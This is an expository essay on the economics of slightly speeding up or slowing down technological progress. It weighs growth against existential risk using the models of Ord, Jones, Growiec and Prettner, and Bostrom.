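# Somewhat Faster or Somewhat Slower: Weighing Small Changes in the Pace of Technological Progress

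## What a small change in the pace of progress is

Technological progress is growth in what people know how to make and do. Economists usually measure it by how much a society can produce per person. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) sets this growth at 2% a year, a central value in macroeconomics, which doubles output per person about every 35 years. Over the long run, progress has made lives longer and more comfortable. It has also produced nuclear weapons, and later inventions could make it even easier to destroy civilization. The worry that growth might endanger civilization goes back at least to *The Limits to Growth*, a report the Club of Rome published in 1972. Because progress brings both benefits and dangers, people can ask whether they would gain if its pace, meaning how quickly a society moves to more advanced technology, were a little higher or lower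 than it is now. Economists call a small shift from the present course a marginal change.

### Three questions about progress

People who argue about progress often confuse three questions: whether it has been good on the whole, whether it should stop, and whether it would now be better slightly faster or slower. They usually base their view about speed on the past. In *On progress and prosperity*, the AI researcher Christiano (2014) writes that he often hears academics, philanthropists and engineers argue that progress has gone along with large gains in quality of life, that the trend should continue, and that adding to progress is therefore very valuable.

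The philosopher Toby Ord identifies a gap in this reasoning in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought. If every kind of progress, moral and political as well as technical, moved ahead by one year, each later year would have the quality of life that the following year would otherwise have had. If life generally gets better, that seems like a gain in almost every year. But humanity will end at some point, and the total effect depends on what causes that end.

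The value of moving all progress ahead by a year depends on whether this also brings forward the end of civilization. If the end comes on a date that progress cannot move, such as when the sun burns out, civilization skips a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the final quality, which may be far higher. If the end comes from an invention that leads to extinction soon after somebody makes it, that invention also arrives a year earlier, so civilization loses a year at today's quality and gains nothing in return. If a year of life today is worth 1 unit and a year at the final quality would be worth 10, the change is worth plus 9 in the first case and minus 1 in the second.

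Ord's chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* derives the general result. Let v₀ be the value of a year now, v₁ the value of a year at humanity's end, and d the number of years by which progress is brought forward. If the end date is fixed, the gain is about (v₁ − v₀) × d. If the end comes earlier by the same number of years, the gain is about −v₀ × d. Neither result depends on how long the future is or how value changes in between, because everything in between still happens, only earlier.

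Ord notes that this does not show that faster progress is bad. His simple case assumes that the end comes earlier by exactly as much as everything else. If jumping ahead a year also let civilization avoid that year's danger, the value could turn positive again. The argument does establish that the historical record cannot settle the matter, because two centuries of evidence about health and income show a lot about how quality of life has changed but nothing about whether the same process is bringing the end closer.

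Stopping progress is different from slightly changing its pace. As Ord points out in the Forethought essay, progress could be better than standing still, and worth protecting for that reason, even if getting it a year sooner would do harm. Stopping and a small change in pace can also have very different effects on risk. In one case that Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss, the danger lies in a series of risky experiments, each with its own fixed chance of disaster. Giving up research would avoid the danger from every experiment not yet run, while running each one a year earlier would leave the total danger unchanged. Someone who accepted this model might therefore have a strong reason to stop but no reason, as far as survival goes, to care about a slightly different speed. If the danger comes instead from weapons that already exist, stopping leaves civilization permanently exposed to them,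 and sooner or later somebody uses them.

Declining to speed progress up is also different from slowing it down. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth the dangers it may bring, makes this distinction when it considers putting effort into goals other than acceleration. Science would continue at its usual pace under such a policy. Someone can oppose a new programme to accelerate research without asking for less research than there is today.

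### Ways of changing the pace

The simplest change is an advance, which moves the whole future path of progress earlier by a fixed amount of time without changing its shape. If output per person grows at 2% a year, a one-year advance makes society about 2% richer in every later year. Ord guesses that a one-year advance might take something like the combined effort of everyone alive working for a year, and he expects realistic advances to be measured in days. At the same growth rate, a one-day advance would raise income by about 0.005% in every later year.

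A growth-rate change alters how fast technology improves, and its effect builds up for as long as the change lasts. If annual growth rises from 2% to 2.1%, the difference after one year is too small to notice. But society is about 5% richer than it would have been after 50 years ((1.021/1.02)^50 ≈ 1.050), about 10% richer after 100 years, and about 63% richer after 500.

A temporary rise in the growth rate gives society a lasting lead, but only a permanent rise keeps widening the gap. If growth drops back to 2% after the 50 years, society keeps its 5% lead, which equals about two and a half years of growth at that rate. Ord doubts that permanent rises are common. If a discovery that speeds up progress was going to happen anyway, making it early only brings forward the date at which progress speeds up. He thinks agriculture was probably like this, since people invented it independently in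 at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, so it may be a better candidate for a discovery that permanently changed the speed of progress.

Advocates of faster growth tend to have the growth rate in mind. In the comments on Max Daniel's post *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021), someone asked why a few hundred years of acceleration should matter if civilization lasts for millions. Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, objected that the issue had always been the rate of growth, not a constant number of years. Daniel accepted that the rate could matter enormously over a short future. Over 500 years, 3% growth gives about 21 doublings and 2% gives about 14, so the faster-growing society ends up roughly a hundred times richer. (A whole percentage point is much more than a marginal change, but the arithmetic is the same.) Daniel added that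 physical limits must end growth at such rates within some thousands of years at most. If there is a ceiling, a higher growth rate gets society to it sooner, and over a very long future the difference shrinks to something much like an advance.

A delay can be treated as a negative advance, so slower progress needs no separate theory. On Ord's account, a small delay is bad in almost exactly the circumstances where a small advance would be good. This analysis assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Speeding up only some of them, as when a government backs vaccines and discourages research that makes pathogens easier to engineer, is a different kind of policy, called differential technological development, with its own arguments.

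### How to measure the danger

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of what the future could hold. The hazard rate is the probability per year that such a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, and the chance of surviving for ever follows from it:

chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

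where e is about 2.718. The exponential is there because each year's danger falls only on a civilization that has got through all the years before. Take a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 100 years, and zero after that. The cumulative risk is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and e^(−0.1) is about 0.905, so civilization has a 90.5% chance of surviving. Multiplying 0.999 by itself a hundred times gives practically the same answer.

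If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be about 37%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of surviving for ever would be zero. Surviving for ever is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. A hazard rate that halves each time the number of years elapsed doubles falls too slowly, because the cumulative risk is still infinite.

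The figure of 0.1% is a conventional assumption; nobody has measured the rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take it from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work and set the present hazard rate in their simulation to match. Natural risks are easier to bound because humans have a long record of surviving them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural hazard rate below one in 870,000 per year. If 0.1% is anywhere near right, almost all of the danger comes from human activity.

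One can also calculate the effect of a small change in the hazard rate. If a policy raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.11% a year for the century of danger, the chance of survival would fall from 90.5% to 89.6%. To weigh that loss against a society 5% richer, one needs to know how much extra risk one would accept for a little more growth.

Applying such a rate requires knowing how speed affects the danger, and it helps to know where the danger comes from. A state risk is danger that lasts as long as society stays at a given level of technology. For example, the longer society is unable to deflect asteroids, the greater the chance that one hits, so there is some reason to leave that state quickly. A transition risk is danger that comes from making a particular technological step, whenever society makes it. This danger does not generally grow with the time the step takes, so there is no presumption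 for haste or delay, and the better choice depends on the details of the step. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where transition risks are called step risks.

### Whose gains and losses count

Two people could agree on every number so far and still disagree about speed, because they value the future differently. Time discounting means counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 14% of the same benefit today. Discounting money because later people will be richer and get less out of each dollar is different, as is discounting a benefit because nobody may be alive to enjoy it.

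On the impersonal view, future people's lives count as much as present people's, including the lives of people who may never exist. An existential catastrophe is then far worse than the deaths it causes, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. On the person-affecting view, only effects on particular people count, and here that means people now alive. Their deaths from age and disease matter a great deal on this view, and a delay in medical progress can shorten their lives in a way that a catastrophe in the distant future cannot.

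The choice between these views can change the verdict on a technology even when the facts are the same. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses the person-affecting view to analyze when to launch an AI far more capable than humans. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting for the sake of people now living. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work and notes that most earlier writing on the trade-off took the impersonal view.

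### Who disputes the question

The progress studies movement, which takes its name from a 2019 article by the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen, wants faster growth. Its members worry that science is slowing down, that new ideas are getting harder to find, and that the growth that began with the Industrial Revolution may be ending. Writers on existential risk, many of them in the effective altruism movement, agree about how much good the Industrial Revolution did, but they would count the hydrogen bomb as a turning point too.

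Crawford (2021), in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, compared humanity to passengers in a car. Both camps want to make the journey and would like to go faster if they were sure they wouldn't crash. Crawford's camp thinks the car is already slowing down and wants to focus on accelerating, with better steering as a lesser concern. The other camp wants better steering before anybody accelerates, and perhaps a lower speed in the meantime. Crawford had the impression that many writers on existential risk saw faster progress as actively harmful. But most of those who answered him were unsure whether faster progress raised or lowered the risk, or thought it acceptable, and believed they could do more good by working on particular dangers.

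Growth economists have studied the subject with formal models. Charles Jones has examined how a society should trade growth against danger when more of one means more of the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that this trade-off is typically illusory, because faster development usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. The December 2025 version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, describes a growth rate at which cumulative risk is lowest. They find that this rate is typically above zero and may easily be high, and that below it a society does not have to choose between being richer and being safer.

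## The indifference curve between growth and risk

Economists describe trade-offs like the one between growth and danger with an indifference curve, a line that joins all the combinations a person regards as equally good. Here the growth rate, g, is on the horizontal axis and the hazard rate, d, is on the vertical axis. The present course is a single point, for example 2% growth and a 0.1% hazard. Points below and to the right of it are better, because they offer more growth and less danger, and points above and to the left are worse. The indifference curve through the present point runs between these two regions and slopes upwards, since a society that takes on more danger needs more growth to be as well off as before.

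The slope of the curve is the amount of extra risk that a society would accept for an extra unit of growth. If the slope is 0.1, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes up for an extra 0.1 percentage points of hazard per year, and a policy that adds a point of growth with a smaller increase in hazard is worth having. The curve is steeper for people who would accept more risk for growth. With the preferences that economists usually assume, it flattens as growth rises, so a society that already grows fast would accept less additional hazard for another point of growth than a slow-growing one would.

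The curve describes only people's preferences, not which combinations of growth and risk a society can reach. If faster growth lowers the hazard, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it often does, a society does not have to accept more risk to grow faster.

### What a year of life is worth

Estimating the slope requires a common unit for survival and income. One such unit is v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts v at about 6 for the average American. The paper is about how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the growth artificial intelligence might bring, but its estimate of v comes from ordinary safety policy.

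American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to get rid of a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists infer such sums partly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so Jones divides $10 million by 40 and gets $250,000 per year of life. That is about 6 times annual consumption per person, which is around $40,000.

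A year of life can be worth more than a year's consumption because the first few thousand dollars a person spends, on food and shelter, do far more good than the last few thousand. In symbols,

v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u(c) is the utility, or well-being, from living for a year at consumption c, with death counted as zero, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more dollar. The bottom of the fraction counts every dollar at the low value of the last one, while the top counts the whole benefit of being alive.

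### Deriving the exchange rate

A common assumption is that utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that doubling someone's income adds the same amount of well-being whether that person is rich or poor. If consumption grows at rate g, a year of life t years from now is then worth v + gt, measured in years of present consumption. Later years count for less, partly because of time discounting and partly because civilization may have ended by then. Let r be the discount rate plus the hazard rate. Adding up all future years gives the value of the future:

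V = v/r + g/r²

With v = 6, g = 2% and r = 2%, this comes to 300 + 50 = 350 years of present consumption.

A small increase in growth, Δg, adds Δg/r² to the total. A small increase in the hazard, Δd, raises r by the same amount and takes away Δd × (v/r² + 2g/r³). The gain and the loss cancel when

Δd/Δg = 1 / (v + 2g/r)

The v term accounts for the lives people lose in a catastrophe, and the 2g/r term for the growth they would have enjoyed. With the same numbers as before, the slope is 1/(6 + 2) = 0.125, so one more percentage point of growth makes up for an extra 0.125 percentage points of yearly hazard.

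Log utility has no upper limit, since enough income can always produce more well-being. Many economists prefer functions in which well-being approaches a ceiling. They describe the difference with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At a coefficient of 1, which is log utility, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar. At a coefficient of 2 it cuts that value to a quarter, and utility takes the form of a constant minus 1/c. The value of the future becomes

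V = (v + 1)/r − 1/(r + g)

or 350 − 25 = 325 years of consumption. Working out the slope in the same way gives

Δd/Δg = 1 / [(v + 1)(1 + g/r)² − 1]

which is 1/27, or about 0.037. A point of growth now pays for less than a third as much danger as it did with log utility.

The result also depends on r. An r of 2% could consist of 1.9% time discounting and a 0.1% hazard. Someone who discounts the future at only 0.1% a year would have an r of 0.2%, and both slopes would be much lower:

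| Acceptable rise in yearly hazard per extra point of growth | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 0.125 points | 0.038 points |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 0.037 points | 0.0012 points |

As r falls, the growth becomes worth more, because its benefits build up over time, but the value of what a catastrophe would destroy rises even faster.

Suppose a policy permanently raises growth from 2% to 2.1% a year and the hazard from 0.1% to 0.11% a year. It adds 0.1 points of hazard for every point of growth. Someone with log utility and an r of 2% should accept it, since they would tolerate a hazard of up to 0.1125% for that much growth. In the other three cases in the table, the policy adds too much hazard. For someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 and an r of 0.2%, the increase is more than 80 times the largest they would accept.

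These figures are illustrative, since the value of life comes from one rich country and r and g are round numbers. The slopes depend far less on v than on r and risk aversion, neither of which is easy to determine by observation. For example, in a later paper Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which would lower v to about 4.5 and raise the slopes at r = 2% to 0.15 and 0.048.

The same formulas give the largest one-off risk of existential catastrophe that an advance would justify. With log utility and an r of 2%, a one-year advance brings 2% extra income, which is worth 0.02/0.02 = 1 year of present consumption out of 350, so it would justify a risk of up to 1/350, or about 0.29%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the advance is worth about half a year's consumption out of 325, which would justify a risk of about 0.15%. For the one-day advances that Ord thinks more realistic,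 the largest justified risks are about 1 in 130,000 and 1 in 240,000, respectively.

### Why the curve flattens

Growth mostly benefits people who are already richer than anyone today, so diminishing returns reduce its value without reducing the harm of dying. After a century of 2% growth, consumption is about 7.4 times its present level. With a relative risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar does about 1/55 as much good as it does now. A catastrophe in that year would still take a whole year of life from everybody, and that year would be worth no less than a year of life today.

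With log utility and the 2% figures, raising growth from 2% to 10% would make up for about 0.75 percentage points of extra yearly hazard. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it would make up for only 0.10 points. Because well-being has an upper limit in this case, no growth rate would make up for more than 0.15 points.

A society's place on the income scale matters for the same reason. If Americans were ten times richer and had the preferences with a ceiling, a year of life would be worth 69 years of their consumption instead of 6, and the slope would fall from 0.037 to about 0.004. For someone who consumes half the American average, it would be about 0.077, twice the American figure. Jones points out that people in poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards. A single exchange rate for the whole world therefore hides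 a disagreement between rich and poor. His earlier paper *Life and Growth* (2016) argued that as societies get richer, it may be best to slow growth, or at least to redirect research towards saving lives.

### Jones's gamble on artificial intelligence

Jones studies a much bigger change in growth than a tenth of a percentage point. In his first model, an advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare decides how many years to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever. After T years of use, consumption is e^(0.1T) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT).

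Running the AI for one more year carries an expected loss of δ × v, the probability of death times the value of life, and gains g, the extra consumption. The planner should continue as long as the gain is larger and stop when v = g/δ, or equivalently δ/g = 1/v. This is the log-utility slope derived above with the term 2g/r omitted, because Jones's survivors have no further growth to lose.

With v at today's 6 and growth of 10%, the planner won't start running the AI if the yearly risk is above 1.67%. Jones tries risks of 1% and 2%, both of which he says he made up. At 2% the planner never runs the AI, and at 1% the planner runs it until people are rich enough that v has risen to 10.

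With log utility, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years at 10% growth. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving 40 years is about 67%, so the planner accepts roughly a 1-in-3 chance of human extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. With a relative risk aversion of 2, v reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. The planner then stops the AI after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years and the risk is 2%.

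The model's guidance changes abruptly between a yearly risk of 1% and one of 2%, and this is as important as the famous 1-in-3 figure. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than a factor of two, so even someone certain about log utility would get no firm guidance from the model.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Society either stays at 2% growth or adopts the AI, which kills everyone immediately with probability δ and otherwise raises growth to 10% permanently. His discount rate and mortality rate also add up to 2%, so the formulas above apply. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the future is worth 325 years of consumption if growth is 2% and 342 if it is 10%. The planner should accept any risk below 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. With a coefficient of 3 the limit is 1.9%, and close to log utility it is 35%.

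If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only a little. Some writers expect AI to bring about a singularity, a moment when growth becomes so fast that output rises without limit. Jones models this as immediate infinite consumption and finds that the acceptable risk rises only from 4.9% to 7.1% with a relative risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 2.6% with 3. With log utility, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and most readers will probably agree. It's a good reason to distrust log utility for enormous gains, but a weaker reason to distrust it for small ones. The highest acceptable risk for 10% growth is about seven times as high with near-log utility as with a coefficient of 2, but for a one-year advance it is only twice as high, at 0.29% compared with 0.15%.

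### Longer lives

Technology can also make people live longer, and this changes Jones's results more than any amount of consumption does. If the AI cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth and a relative risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9% to 29%. With a relative risk aversion of 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

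Ordinary mortality and existential risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". To someone who cares about staying alive, a 1% chance of dying of cancer and a 1% chance of dying with everyone else are equally bad. The value of a year of life saved doesn't diminish as people get richer. In the formulas, a lower death rate reduces r directly.

A fall in the death rate therefore offsets an equal rise in hazard. Suppose an extra point of growth also brought better medicine that lowered the yearly death rate by 0.05 percentage points. That alone would offset 0.05 points of extra hazard, more than the 0.037 points that the extra consumption would offset with a relative risk aversion of 2. Anyone who thinks well-being has a ceiling should therefore care much more about how progress affects health than how it affects income.

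Part of the effect comes from counting more people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate also means a larger population. He checks this with a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year, all live for a fixed time, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange. In one of Jones's examples with a singularity and a relative risk aversion of 2, lower discounting reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double.

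### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so much less risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find far stricter limits than Jones. (People who work on AI use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that it leads to human extinction.) They compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI systems take over the main decisions and growth rises to between 5% and 40%. If the goals of those systems conflict with human survival, everybody dies immediately. With a discount rate of 3%, growth of 30% and a relative risk aversion of 1.5, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%. (The figure in the paper's text is 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028.) The limit falls to about 1 in 87,000 with a relative risk aversion of 2 and rises to 45% with log utility.

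Risk aversion explains only part of the difference from Jones. He adds a constant to the utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as American safety policy implies. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and then measure today's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. Their results imply a multiple of about 47,000, which looks more like annual consumption in dollars. With so high a starting point, the price of life rises steeply as risk aversion increases:

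| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life | Highest acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 45% | about 11 years of consumption | about 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 | about 16% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | about 47,000 | about 8% |

The last column keeps their growth and discount rates and changes only the value of life. Nobody behaves as though a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption, let alone 47,000. People who did would give up practically everything they own to avoid tiny dangers. The very low limits at 1.5 and 2 therefore give little reason to think that Jones's limits are too high.

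Growiec and Prettner also consider later dangers. With a risk aversion of 1.5, their planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. This is consistent with the limit of 0.28% for immediate extinction, because at a discount rate of 3% everything that happens after 196 years makes up only about 0.28% of the value of the future. In another version, the yearly hazard rises towards a maximum as people consume more. For growth of 30%, the highest acceptable maximum is about 1.7% a year with log utility and about 0.009% with a risk aversion of 1.5. The second figure again depends on the very high value placed on life.

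### Spending money on safety

Besides giving up growth, a society can also become safer by paying for safety directly. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones applies the $10 million value of life to this choice. An average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If spending could remove such a risk over two decades, it would be worth around 5% of GDP a year. These figures include only the value of people's own remaining lives, not the lives of later generations.

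The paper's full model assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Money can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The March 2025 version of the paper finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

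These percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones values removing all of the avoidable risk at 0.6 years of GDP, and the spending would not remove all of it. The model seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. If it counted all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend in the main case would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded about 2.4%.

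The general conclusion may still hold for people who think the danger is greater. If the cost is counted in full, a 5% risk would justify spending about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Caring about later generations would also raise the amount. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, his own figure for the main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

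### From one death to everyone's

All these calculations take the price people put on small risks to themselves and apply it to the death of everyone. For marginal changes, the size of the risk is a smaller problem than the step from one person's death to everyone's. An extra hazard of 0.0125 percentage points is a 1 in 8,000 chance per year, similar to the dangers of some ordinary jobs. Jones's 1-in-3 gamble is much further from any risk people have put a price on.

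Covid-19 offers a rough comparison for a danger to a whole society. Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which assumed a mortality rate of 0.44%, implied that people should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. The 4% is what Americans happened to lose, not the most they would have paid, so the gap doesn't show that the price of life is too high. As Jones says, there is little reason to think that the response was the best one. But the gap does mean that nobody has yet confirmed the price on the scale of a country, let alone a species.

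Extinction also differs from many separate deaths. In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everybody dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different and that this could lead to lower limits. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary explanation, which is that a family or a species can make up for individual deaths by having more children, but nobody can make up for extinction. They cite the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who found that evolution should make people more averse to dangers that strike everyone together than to equal dangers that strike people separately.

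Growiec and Prettner suggest that extra aversion of this kind would add to the discount rate. That accounts for the existing danger, but not fully for a change in it. If people minded a point of extinction hazard twice as much as a point of ordinary mortality, they would accept only about half as much of it for each point of growth, and the slope would fall from 0.125 to about 0.06. A price based on people's own deaths also leaves out whatever they would pay to save their descendants, and including that would flatten the curve further.

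The measure of risk aversion has a similar weakness. Economists estimate it partly from how people spread their spending over time, then use the same number to decide how much extinction risk a society should accept. Growiec and Prettner admit it isn't clear that people's saving habits reveal much about how they would weigh the end of humanity. They also expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will decide whether to take the gamble with AI, and that these people will probably be much more willing to take it than the average person.

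## How the trade changes when the distant future counts

Jones's limits on acceptable risk come from what people will pay to protect their own lives, and his discounting gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next few generations. With log utility, 2% growth and a 2% discount rate, about 97% of the value of the future falls within the next 200 years. Someone who takes the impersonal view and doesn't discount also has to count everything after that, and humanity could last for millions or even billions of years.

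### What a delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that an advanced civilization could settle the stars and support enormous numbers of people there. He puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³. He estimates that each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, using designs that engineers have already outlined. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If computers can run minds with experiences like ours, the supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ people at once. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

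People who doubt that a computer could have experiences can count only biological humans. With 10 billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second. Bostrom says his argument depends only on the rough size of these numbers.

Bostrom needs three more premises to conclude that lost lives mean lost value. The lives would have to be worth living, which he thinks likely for any civilization able to settle the stars. One person's happiness must not count for less because many other people are happy too. And a good life must count the same whenever it happens. He thinks the second premise can be weaker, as long as a significant part of what matters adds up across people in this way. Someone who also values diversity, for example, might think each additional billion people adds less diversity than the last, but would still regard the loss as huge.

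So far, this argument favors hurrying, because settling the supercluster one second earlier would create more lives than almost any charity could save.

### Why one percentage point is worth ten million years

The same premises imply that never reaching the stars would be far worse than reaching them late. Galaxies last for billions of years, while Bostrom expects any delay people could realistically cause to last years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

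He doesn't spell out the calculation, but it is short. Suppose a settled civilization would last a billion years and every year would be worth the same. An extra 1% chance of having that future is worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million. The exact figure depends on the chance of survival. If it rises from 80% to 81%, the delay D that cancels the gain is given by

0.80 × 1 billion = 0.81 × (1 billion − D)

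which makes D about 12 million years. If the civilization would last 10 billion years, D is ten times as long.

On these assumptions, a one-year advance justifies an extra risk of at most about one in a billion. With log utility and a 2% discount rate, the same advance would justify an extra risk of 0.29%, nearly three million times as much.

The calculation assumes that the stars burn out on a fixed schedule, so that a year of delay is lost for good. It also assumes that a 1% chance of a vast number of lives is worth 1% of those lives. The weakest assumption is that a civilization that survives the present danger is then safe. The distant future dominates the decision only for people who think the danger will eventually pass. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity would last only another 1,000 years on average, and one percentage point of risk would be worth 10 years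 of delay rather than 10 million.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, which does not necessarily mean wanting slower progress. If faster progress made humanity safer, the case for speed would be just as strong by his figures. Later writers have mostly kept his point about safety. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase typically mean the cost of never expanding into space, or of doing it badly, rather than of doing it late.

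### Ord's curves

In his Forethought essay, Ord asks whether an advance is worth having at all. He draws quality of life as a curve that generally rises over time, so an advance that moves the curve a year to the left raises quality of life at most dates. Advocates of progress have that gain in mind, but they leave out the right-hand end of the curve.

Ord gets his results for a fixed and a moving end by dividing the area under the curve into three parts. A is the coming year, B is everything after it until humanity's end, and C is the year that would have followed that end. Without the advance, the future is worth A + B. With it, the future is worth B + C if the end is fixed, and only B if the end moves too. He compares the moving end to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, since the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

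Progress doesn't change the date on which an asteroid, a supervolcano or the death of the sun would end humanity, unless people learn how to prevent the disaster. Nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy and decadence could come sooner if progress came sooner. Instead of extinction, the end could be a permanent totalitarian regime that made life worse than it is today. In that case, it would matter whether progress had brought forward the date the regime took power.

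The loss from delay that Bostrom describes belongs to the case where the end date is fixed, because the stars burn out at the same time whether or not anyone is using them. Ord classes it as a temporary advance, in which humanity reaches its full size sooner but its final decline happens when it otherwise would have. The gain from a temporary advance is the value of a year at the time the lead disappears minus the value of a year now, regardless of how humanity ends.

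Ord thinks economists missed the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. He says this reminds him of a Ponzi scheme, since people in each year receive the benefits of the next, and there is never a last year when people go without.

### When an advance stops being worthwhile

Suppose a year at the present level is worth 1 and humanity's last year would be worth 50. A one-year advance gains 49 if the end is fixed and loses 1 if the end moves with progress. If q is the probability that it moves, the expected gain is

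49 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 49 − 50q

which is zero when q is 98%. In general, the advance stops being worthwhile when q reaches 1 minus the ratio of the present year's value to the last year's.

| Value of the last year (present year = 1) | Gain if the end is fixed | Loss if the end moves | Probability of a moving end at which the advance stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
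| 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 50 | 49 | 1 | 98% |

The second row matches a footnote in the Forethought essay, where Ord calculates that if the final years are 10 times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough. He calls this a promising way to save the expected value of progress. It also weakens his main claim that ignorance about humanity's end undermines the case for advancing progress. Someone who expects the last year to be worth 50 and gives a fixed end only a 5% chance should still welcome the advance, which would gain 1.5 on average.

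The gain from an advance depends on how good the last year would be in futures where the end is fixed. If a supervolcano killed everyone next century, the last year might not be much better than this one, and the advance would gain very little. But natural risks are very small, so a fixed end would probably come very late. By then life might be far better than it is now, although a civilization near its end might have declined.

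The end could also move by more or less than the advance. In the example with a final value of 50, an advance of one year remains worthwhile as long as it brings the end less than 0.98 years closer. If it brought the end two years closer, humanity would lose 51, which is much worse than the small loss in Ord's second case.

Effects on risk are therefore likely to matter more than the advance itself. Ord calculates that if humanity would otherwise last a million years, a one-year advance is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. Even if the date of humanity's end were fixed, an advance that raised the risk by more than one in a million would do more harm than good.

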